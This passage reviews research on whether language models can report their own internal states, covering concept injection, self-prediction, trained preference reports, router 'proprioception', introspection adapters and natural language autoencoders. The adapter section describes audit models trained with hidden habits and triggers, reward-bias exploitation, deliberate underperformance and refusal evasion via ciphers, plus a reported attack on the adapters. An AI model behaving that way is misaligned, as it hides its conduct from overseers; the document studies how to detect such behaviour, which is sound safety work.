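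In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 500 concepts, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. The table compares some of their results with Lindsey's. A model "notices" if it reports an injection, whether or not it names the right concept.

| Model | Result counted | With injection | Without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | notices and names | about 20% | 0% |
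| Gemma 3 27B, strength 4 | notices | 39.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | notices | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2, refusal direction removed | notices | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | notices | about 40% | 42.3% |

The last row shows why a detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate. Before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Lindsey found that Claude models trained only to continue text also failed to distinguish the two cases.

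Macar and colleagues traced the change through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage. Training on example answers did not help. The model could tell trials with an injected concept from trials without one only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Its false alarms then fell to about zero. Training on these pairs seems to give the model a firm default answer of "no", which an injection can override.

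Removing the refusal direction nearly closed the recognition gap on prefills, but it increased detection of planted concepts. In Gemma, it made detection about six times as frequent at strength 2, and the share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Macar and colleagues suggest that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which also suppresses correct reports. Because the effects on the two tasks were opposite, noticing a planted concept and disowning a prefilled answer probably rely on different mechanisms. Lindsey's results support this, since the two tasks worked best with injections in different layers.

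### A signal that the model does not report

In Lindsey's experiment, the vector was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed it before questioning the model. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming, and nine concepts including cats, death and creativity. They added a concept's vector to layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 layers while it processed a short first exchange with fixed wording. A model stores some intermediate results for text it has processed and uses them when reading what follows. The researchers then switched the vector off and asked the model whether they had injected a concept, so these stored results were the only remaining trace of it.

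An injection raised the probability that the model answered "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so its answers showed almost no sign of detection. The researchers then applied the *logit lens*, a technique that treats the activations of an intermediate layer as if they came from the last layer and converts them into token probabilities. A clear difference between injected and normal runs appeared from about layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. That probability dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

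The model may be detecting the injection and then suppressing the report. The logit lens can't establish this by itself, because the last layers may instead be correcting a premature "yes". But an experimenter who looked only at the answers would have wrongly concluded that the injection left hardly any usable trace.

#### Information about introspection

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model can draw on stored results from earlier text, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Texts of the same length about gardening or the history of introspection in psychology helped much less.

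Telling the model what was really happening to it doesn't seem to have helped, though. The researchers measured accuracy by averaging the rates of correct answers with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. With the document and a true description of the intervention, accuracy was 70%. It was 84% when they falsely said they had retrained the model's weights, and also 84% when they vaguely asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient and added meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Giving a model information about introspection therefore doesn't reliably improve its reports.

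The researchers also asked Qwen to pick the injected concept from a numbered list. With the most favourable prompt, the readings from layer 62 contained 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The readings were correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

### Reporting where the concept is

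The experiments so far leave some room for interpretation, because either a model grades free-form replies or a researcher reads intermediate layers. Zou and colleagues avoided both by asking the model to locate the planted concept. Their prompt lists ten words, numbered 0 to 9. They add a concept vector to the activations at one of the words or leave all ten alone, and the model has to reply with that word's number or "none". They also tried letters and number words as labels, and shuffled the labels.

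For each model, the researchers started with a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the model located best in preliminary runs. They then tested it on 100 of these with new word lists. The accuracies in the table therefore don't apply to concepts in general. Each accuracy is an average over the six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%.

| Model | Right position, with injection | Right "none", without injection |
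|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9% | 87.8% |

Accuracy in individual conditions differed widely from the averages. Gemma found the right position 84% of the time with digits in order, but only 39% of the time with shuffled number words. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection, so it usually reported an injection that wasn't there.

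#### Gates and routers

Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce the report. They studied *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. To test a head, they replaced its output in one run with its output in another run on the same text.

They found 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call *gate heads*, that influence whether the model reports an injection at all. Gemma answered "none" in 23.8% of injected runs. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their outputs from a run without an injection, it answered "none" in 80.7%, although the vector was still there. The reverse also worked. Copying gate-head outputs from an injected run into a normal one raised Gemma's reports of an injection from 12.2% to 62.6%. (The heads in the two tests overlap but are not identical, because the researchers searched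 for them separately.)

In a later layer, one or two *router heads* help determine which position the model names. The researchers took a run with no injection and copied in gate-head outputs from an injection at one position and router-head outputs from an injection at another. All three models named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of runs and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the researchers copied in only the router-head outputs and left the gate heads' outputs as they were, the models still mostly answered "none".

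These results are strong evidence of grounding, but they also show how the reports can be false. Altering the heads makes a model report a position where nothing was injected, and resetting the gate heads makes it report no injection when one is still present. The study covers only models of up to 12 billion parameters and tests each at a single layer and strength.

Macar and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Gemma 3 27B, with different components. Some internal features promote the answer "no" by default, and many weaker features that respond to an injection suppress these "no" features. When the researchers reset the "no" features to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tested naming alone, by supplying an opening that said an injection had been detected. Resetting the features then lowered the model's success at naming the concept much less, from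 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore seem to depend on largely separate processes.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports that large open models could also detect an anomaly without reliably naming it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". One of Lindsey's models, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests, also often named "apple" when it reported an injected concept and there was none. A model may produce such guesses when it has inferred that a word was injected but has no information about which one.

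### Could the model be reacting to something simpler?

A "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write about bread, and claiming to detect an injected thought gives it an opportunity to do so. Lindsey tested this explanation by changing the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about a concept of its choice. Opus 4.1 could then mention bread without claiming a detection, yet it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues used a prompt that rewarded detection but penalized any mention of a concept, and their models still detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms. The location task is even harder to explain this way, because being more likely to write about bread doesn't help a model answer "6".

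The same explanation does fit some other results. When Lindsey simply asked models what they were thinking about, several named the injected concept. He treats this as weaker evidence, as in his imagined case of "love".

#### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might also disrupt a model in a way that makes it say "yes" more often to any question. Lindsey tested his vectors on 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. The evidence from open models is less clear. Macar and colleagues cite a test by Godet on Mistral 22B, in which steering pushed the model towards "yes" about as much on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the question about injected thoughts.

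Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection had almost no effect on the probability of "yes" for plain factual questions, but raised it by up to 25.8 percentage points for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, this increase was larger than the one for the question about injection. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from general uncertainty. But uncertainty can't explain how the model often identified the concept, or how smaller models in the other study picked the right position out of ten.

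#### Any large change to the activations

A random vector doesn't work as well as a concept vector of the same length, so models aren't reacting only to the size of the disturbance. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength at which it did well with concepts. Random vectors had almost no effect on Qwen's answers in *Latent Introspection*. In the location task, the three models found random vectors 0% to 7% of the time, and reported a position no more often than they did with no injection.

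The comparison in the location task somewhat favors concepts over random vectors. Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that worked best, did not select among the random vectors, and chose the layer and strength to suit concepts. The result still shows that a vector's size alone isn't enough for the models to locate it. The analysis of the gate heads supports this. Concepts that the models located well changed the heads' inputs only slightly more than poorly located ones did, but the heads responded more strongly to those changes.

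#### Any unusual state, whatever caused it

Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, a problem that none of these controls addresses. They added a condition that left the activations untouched but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

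Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern: they correctly detected many injected thoughts and raised few false alarms in control trials. Singh and colleagues note that if this test measured introspection, Llama would be considerably better at it than Claude. But both models also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had created the obsession.

That mistake is partly understandable, because a model that can answer only "injected thought" or "nothing" might reasonably choose "injected thought" when a prompt has just given it an obsession. So Singh and colleagues added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

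These models evidently can't tell where an unusual state came from, even when the cause is written in the prompt. This doesn't make their reports worthless. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source, and that a system without that monitoring could learn to tell the sources apart. But until a model passes this test, "I detect an injected thought" should be taken to mean at most "something here is unusual." Claude has not taken the test, because outsiders can't alter its activations.

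### Planted vectors and odd prompts

A model that can notice a planted concept may still not notice that a garbled prompt is affecting it. Lindsey suggests that noticing an injection requires the model to compare its activations with those expected from the rest of the context. Garbled prompts can also produce unusual activations, which the probes described earlier could distinguish from those of natural prompts. But these activations result from the text itself and don't conflict with it, so a mechanism that detects such conflicts may not respond to them.

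The model can also read an odd prompt, whereas an injected concept is present only in its activations. Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that the model may handle these two kinds of information differently. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, and asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models could do both well above chance, so the injected concept had not simply replaced the sentence. A garbled prompt can't be separated in this way, because a fragment such as "aerate soil" is both part of the text and part of what steers the model.

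Soft prompts and neologisms are closer to planted concepts, because they are also vectors that match no ordinary word. The location task is the closest match. For Gemma 3 12B, Zou and colleagues added a vector to one word in a list of ten, right after the first layer. The vector was five times as long as the word's own activations, so little of the original word can have remained. The model was in effect reading nine words and one strange vector, and it usually found the vector. When the researchers replaced one word with an unrelated real word and left the activations alone, the models identified it at most 11% of the time. But the researchers had asked about hidden changes rather than odd words, and one unrelated word in a list of ten is not very strange.

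Noticing a strange vector is much easier for a model than explaining it. Models that noticed a planted concept often could not name it, even though each concept was a single word. None of these experiments asked a model what a vector would make it do. Their most reliable finding is that some models notice when something is unusual. At best, that would support a reply like Llama 2's to a garbled prompt, which described the input as "a cryptic message".

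## Training models to report on themselves

The models that noticed planted concepts had no special training for the task. Training is an obvious way to improve self-reports, but a model that scores higher afterward may have learned either to use information about itself or what right answers to such questions usually look like. Training on prefilled answers seems to have taught mostly what right answers look like, and the soft-prompt translator carried the same risk.

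### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about what they would say, without saying it first. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer to "What would be the second character of your response?" is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They were trained on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested on six other datasets, though the kinds of question stayed the same.

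Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each kind of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Better guessing could explain that gain, so the researchers also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy, which gives the 17-point advantage reported earlier. The advantage doesn't depend on which model is more capable, since GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). More data would probably not have closed the gap, because in a separate check GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. For GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

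Two other results are hard to explain as learned patterns. The training examples gave only a model's most likely answer, but the trained models also learned something about how likely their other answers were. A model that names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10% should estimate a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On lists of animals, training Llama on its own answers cut its average error on such estimates from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's answers cut the error only to 21.3.

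In the other experiment, the researchers gave the trained GPT-4o further training on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour, but it changed how GPT-4o answered many other prompts. On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old answer 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting its old answers.

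The method failed when the answer was long. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. The training also did not consistently improve results on most of a broader test of models' knowledge about themselves.

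Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use *self-simulation*: they work out the beginning of their answer, then extract the property they need. This would explain why they can predict a letter but not the mood of a whole review. It would also limit how much such training could help with odd prompts. A model that can simulate its next word might correctly predict that a garbled prompt will make it begin with "Hennepin", but be unable to explain why or describe the rest of the answer.

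### Knowledge of oneself or of similar models

A model can predict itself well just because it is similar to itself. Two models with nearly the same training will often make the same first guess, so each can predict the other by reporting its own guess. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies, so each is a fairly weak comparison for the other.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested models on judgments about language. According to a summary by Atkinson and colleagues, similarity between models largely explained the advantage models had in reporting on themselves. This evidence suggests that a model has no special access to its own linguistic knowledge that a very similar model lacks.

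This weakens the case for privileged access more than the case for self-simulation. An exact copy of Llama would predict Llama as well as Llama itself does, by running the same computation. If a closely related model does nearly as well, both may be simulating. The comparison does rule out a large advantage unique to the model itself. Singh and colleagues make a related point about the work of Li, Guo and colleagues, who trained models to explain their own activations. A model's own activations are already in the format it uses, while another model first has to learn that format, so we should expect the first model to have an advantage even without a special faculty for introspection.

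Self-prediction seems to fail the stricter test of Song, Lederman and colleagues, which lets the outsider use any method that takes no more computation. An outsider who can run Llama doesn't need to ask it to predict the second letter of its answer, because running the prompt and reading the answer takes about as much computation. Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks therefore have no practical use. Singh and colleagues, however, count self-simulation as privileged access, because an outsider who has only the prompt can't see the simulated answer, but they deny that it involves monitoring anything.

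So the dispute is partly about how much the outsider may do. The strict version is the useful one for someone with a strange prompt, because a self-report is worth having if it is more accurate or takes less effort than trying the prompt a few times.

### Decision weights that nobody stated

Predicting an answer is different from explaining it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested explanations, using the design that Atkinson and colleagues later adopted for their fictitious characters. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose for 100 characters, each with one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher value of

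w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is one attribute of the option, put on a common scale. The models saw 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. The researchers then had them make 50 new choices per character and used these to estimate the weights that the models were really using.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices, and they couldn't guess the answers from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the same questions. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

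| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices and intended weights | .84 | .87 |
| Original model's reports and trained model's weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports after training on choices only | .54 | .50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | .74 | .75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

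A correlation of .54 is well above guessing, but it means the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones. After further training on correct reports for half the characters, the models' results on the other half came close to the highest correlation anyone has measured in people asked about their own decisions, which is about .80.

The last two rows concern characters whose choices the models had never trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so the models used whatever preferences they already had. The improvement shows that training on reports helps beyond the preferences that the researchers had put in. But the weights here were not randomly assigned, so a model could use common sense to guess them. A model might give better answers because it has a better idea of what Jean Valjean would plausibly like, or because it has learned how to use the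 scale, such as giving a negative number for a dislike. Asking a different model to guess the same weights after the same training would help to separate these explanations.

Singh and colleagues note that outsiders could also get the information in the reports, because anyone who can collect the model's choices can estimate the weights from them, as Plunkett and colleagues did. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character, so a strict test would check whether ten choices would have revealed the weights less accurately.

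### A stored fact or a shared cause

Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but they argue that training on Macbeth's choices may have given the model a stored fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings." The model could later recite this fact without observing anything about how it makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and take no position on whether their models introspect.

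The experiments by Singh and colleagues don't settle this, because they deliberately studied models without such training. They tested concept injection and the two label-prediction studies mentioned in the first section. In one of those studies, by Ji-An and colleagues, the model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and learned from examples how to label them. The labels came from a classifier trained to detect unethical acts from the model's activations. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical judgments before training that classifier, the labels still depended on the activations but no longer had a clear meaning. The model's accuracy dropped almost to the level of always picking the more common label.

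The other study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave models false evidence, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was present inside the model, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. For the true answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier that saw only the embeddings of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively. In both studies, a model could have succeeded by reading the text. Random decision weights can't be worked out that way, so the stored fact remains the main alternative explanation for Plunkett and colleagues' result.

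#### Where the model keeps its preferences

Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3 on characters' choices alone. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report the new preferences accurately. After training, the reports of the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers can't explain. So a model can learn a preference without becoming able to report it.

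In the largest model, the preferences seem to have moved to earlier layers. The training added small sets of extra weights to every layer. When the researchers removed these layer by layer, the later, accurate version of the model responded five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They suspect that a preference has to be available early enough in the computation for the part of the model that produces descriptions to use it. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences and retrained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate in each case.

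The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported the preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, while in the inaccurate ones reporting still relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49.

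The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

This is good evidence against one version of the stored-fact objection, in which the model learns to choose in one place and learns a matching description somewhere else. However, the accurate models were all built on a late stage of training and the inaccurate ones on an early stage, so part of the difference may reflect the stage rather than the accuracy of the reports. The scores also overlap a good deal, and Atkinson and colleagues say the scores can be used to tell groups of models apart but not individual models.

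Another version of the objection remains. The model may have stored "Gregor Samsa dislikes noise" and use the same fact to choose a washing machine and to answer questions. Its report would then be grounded, but the model still wouldn't be observing its decision as it happens. This hardly matters for predicting what the model will do, but it matters a lot for odd prompts, because the model has had no training on the effects of a new garbled string and so has no stored fact about them to look up.

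### Reports about a single computation

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report on events that change from one token to the next, which leaves them much less room to answer from stored facts. Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, rather than to introspection, because others can check whether the report is right.

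His main example uses *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In one model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. Other questions are about which token the model ranked second or third most likely at some point in the text, or what it would have predicted if it had stopped at an earlier layer.

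Training changes a model's weights and therefore which experts it uses, so Geiping took each correct answer from the same computation that the model was learning to describe. To discourage the model from guessing from the text, he kept a running table of the most common answer for each token and question. If the table's answer was correct for an example, that example counted only a tenth as much in training.

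The models learned to answer many of these questions, including those about experts and alternative tokens. They did not learn to report what share of the routing weight the leading expert had received. When the correct answer had changed during training, they mostly gave the current one. They could also answer questions about longer conversations than those they had trained on.

A harder test used cases where two experts score almost equally. Tiny rounding differences can then change which one comes first, depending on whether the computer processes the text alone or with others, even though the model's input is the same. The trained models still named one of the two experts, but when the winner changed, they could only guess which one it was. They therefore fail Geiping's own standard, which requires a natural change in the internal state to change the report even if the text stays the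 same. The models may be inferring the router's probable choice from much the same information the router uses, without reading its actual choice.

Geiping also forced the router to make different choices. The models trained in open conversation still named the altered choice more often than chance, except when he replaced the first-ranked expert with a completely random one. This exception matters because a random expert is the hardest to guess from the text.

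In 2023, Perez and Long proposed that training models on checkable questions about themselves might improve their answers to uncheckable ones. Geiping's results offer little support for this so far. His models claimed human attributes less often and did slightly better on some questions about their own behaviour, but their honesty and the faithfulness of their reasoning hardly changed.

### One adapter for many models

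Preferences and routing are convenient to study, but a developer is more likely to want to know whether a model has picked up a harmful habit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter that makes many different models describe what they have learned. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can be added to a model without changing its existing ones.

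They began with Llama 3.3 70B and made hundreds of versions of it, each with a known habit. One version played down fire risks, one always chose the cheapest home, and one added mistakes when a user asked it to correct spelling. They then trained one adapter A on all these versions together. With Δᵢ standing for the changes that gave version i its habit, training looked for the adapter with the lowest average value of

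−log P(yᵢ | x, M + Δᵢ + A),

where M is the original model, x is a general question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and yᵢ is a correct description of the habit. Only A could change. In a second stage, the researchers trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports over invented ones.

One group of models used to train the adapter had a strange habit only when the prompt contained a trigger, which could be a meaningless string of words, digits and underscores. The adapter learned to make these models describe such habits. The triggers resemble the odd inputs in the earlier sections, but the researchers had first trained each model to respond to its trigger, whereas a garbled prompt affects an ordinary model without that training.

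#### Detection results

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden habits, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to confess them. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit, succeeding if any guess was correct. With the adapter, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, a modest improvement over the next best method, which reached 53%. The best method that examines a model's internals reached 44%.

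Other tests gave more detail about what the reports contain:

- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's reports identified the willingness to help with harmful requests in 57.8% of attempts, but the reports never mentioned the cipher.
- One model had learned to exploit 52 biases of the system that scored its answers. The adapter revealed 16 of these habits, compared with 2 without it, but the model never said that it was trying to get high scores.
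- Two models deliberately did badly on certain tests, and ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their replies described something like deliberate underperformance. So did 15.8% of the replies from models that did nothing of the kind.

In the first two cases, the adapter revealed what the models do but not the condition or goal behind it. Such lists of behaviors can still help an investigator, who can test each one.

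#### Why better guessing is not the whole explanation

The same adapter goes on every model, so it can't contain the information that one model promotes Russia and another flatters its users. If it produces the right description for each, the differences between the descriptions must come from the models. Very small adapters make this clearer. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as with no adapter. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly draws out knowledge the models already have. They don't claim this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

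Many of the errors still come from guessing. When a model has none of the habits from the training set, the adapter tends to make it claim one of them anyway. This is especially common with the original Llama model, and accounts for many of the habits it reported. The answers also depend on the choice of training examples. Including a group of harmless models lowered the rate of correct reports on one kind of AuditBench model from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter had learned to expect harmless habits.

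Larger models benefited more from introspection adapters. Among Qwen3 models with adapters, the rate of correct reports about new habits of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. More varied training helped with familiar kinds of habit, but the 14-billion-parameter model's rate on AuditBench levelled off at about 10%. A later attack reportedly defeated introspection adapters, so the absence of a worrying report is weak evidence that a model is safe.

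### Turning activations into text

An adapter changes how a model answers questions. Researchers can instead leave the model unchanged and train a separate system to read its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such system, the *natural language autoencoder*, in 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how it works and criticizes what people infer from it.

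The tool consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation where it would normally receive the embedding of a word, and writes a short description in English. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to recreate the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the recreated one, training tries to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. The researchers report the result as

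1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always giving the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the scores were between about 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require readable English, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text that preceded each activation, then penalized it for drifting too far from that style. Without these measures, the two copies might have developed a private code, much as the search for evil twins produces gibberish.

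#### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this test and still be false. The test measures how well a description identifies a state, not whether it correctly says what the state does, as an explanation must. In their invented example, the verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first half alone. If the second half said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score might hardly change.

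This is an argument rather than an experiment, but some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support it. They removed individual claims about the preceding text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, so the score favours true claims to some extent. But removing a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than removing an unrelated one, which suggests that the score partly rewards claims that are false but close to the truth. Both trends were noisy. The verbalizer also didn't invent fewer claims as training went on. The test covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check, and none about what the model was doing with it.

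The descriptions can still be useful. In one case, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet and, according to the description, planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and the researchers used the descriptions to find faulty training data. Both findings depend on a further check outside the tool. Šekrst and Geld worry about hidden goals and similar cases, where the tool would be most valuable and such checks are hardest to make.

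#### Why this is not a self-report

A separate copy of the model, trained as a verbalizer, writes the description, and the model whose activations the tool reads never sees it. A false description is therefore the tool's error and shows nothing about the original model's honesty or self-knowledge. This separation can help, because a model that has learned not to confess can make its self-reports unreliable but has no direct control over what the verbalizer writes. However, the verbalizer is itself a language model and can add plausible details that were never in the activation.

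For an odd prompt, the plug-in test would be a better check than the reconstruction score. A researcher could have the verbalizer describe the activation at the end of a garbled string, then use that description as the prompt. This would compare the description with what the original prompt does, although a good result would not guarantee a correct explanation, as Gemma's "lack" showed.
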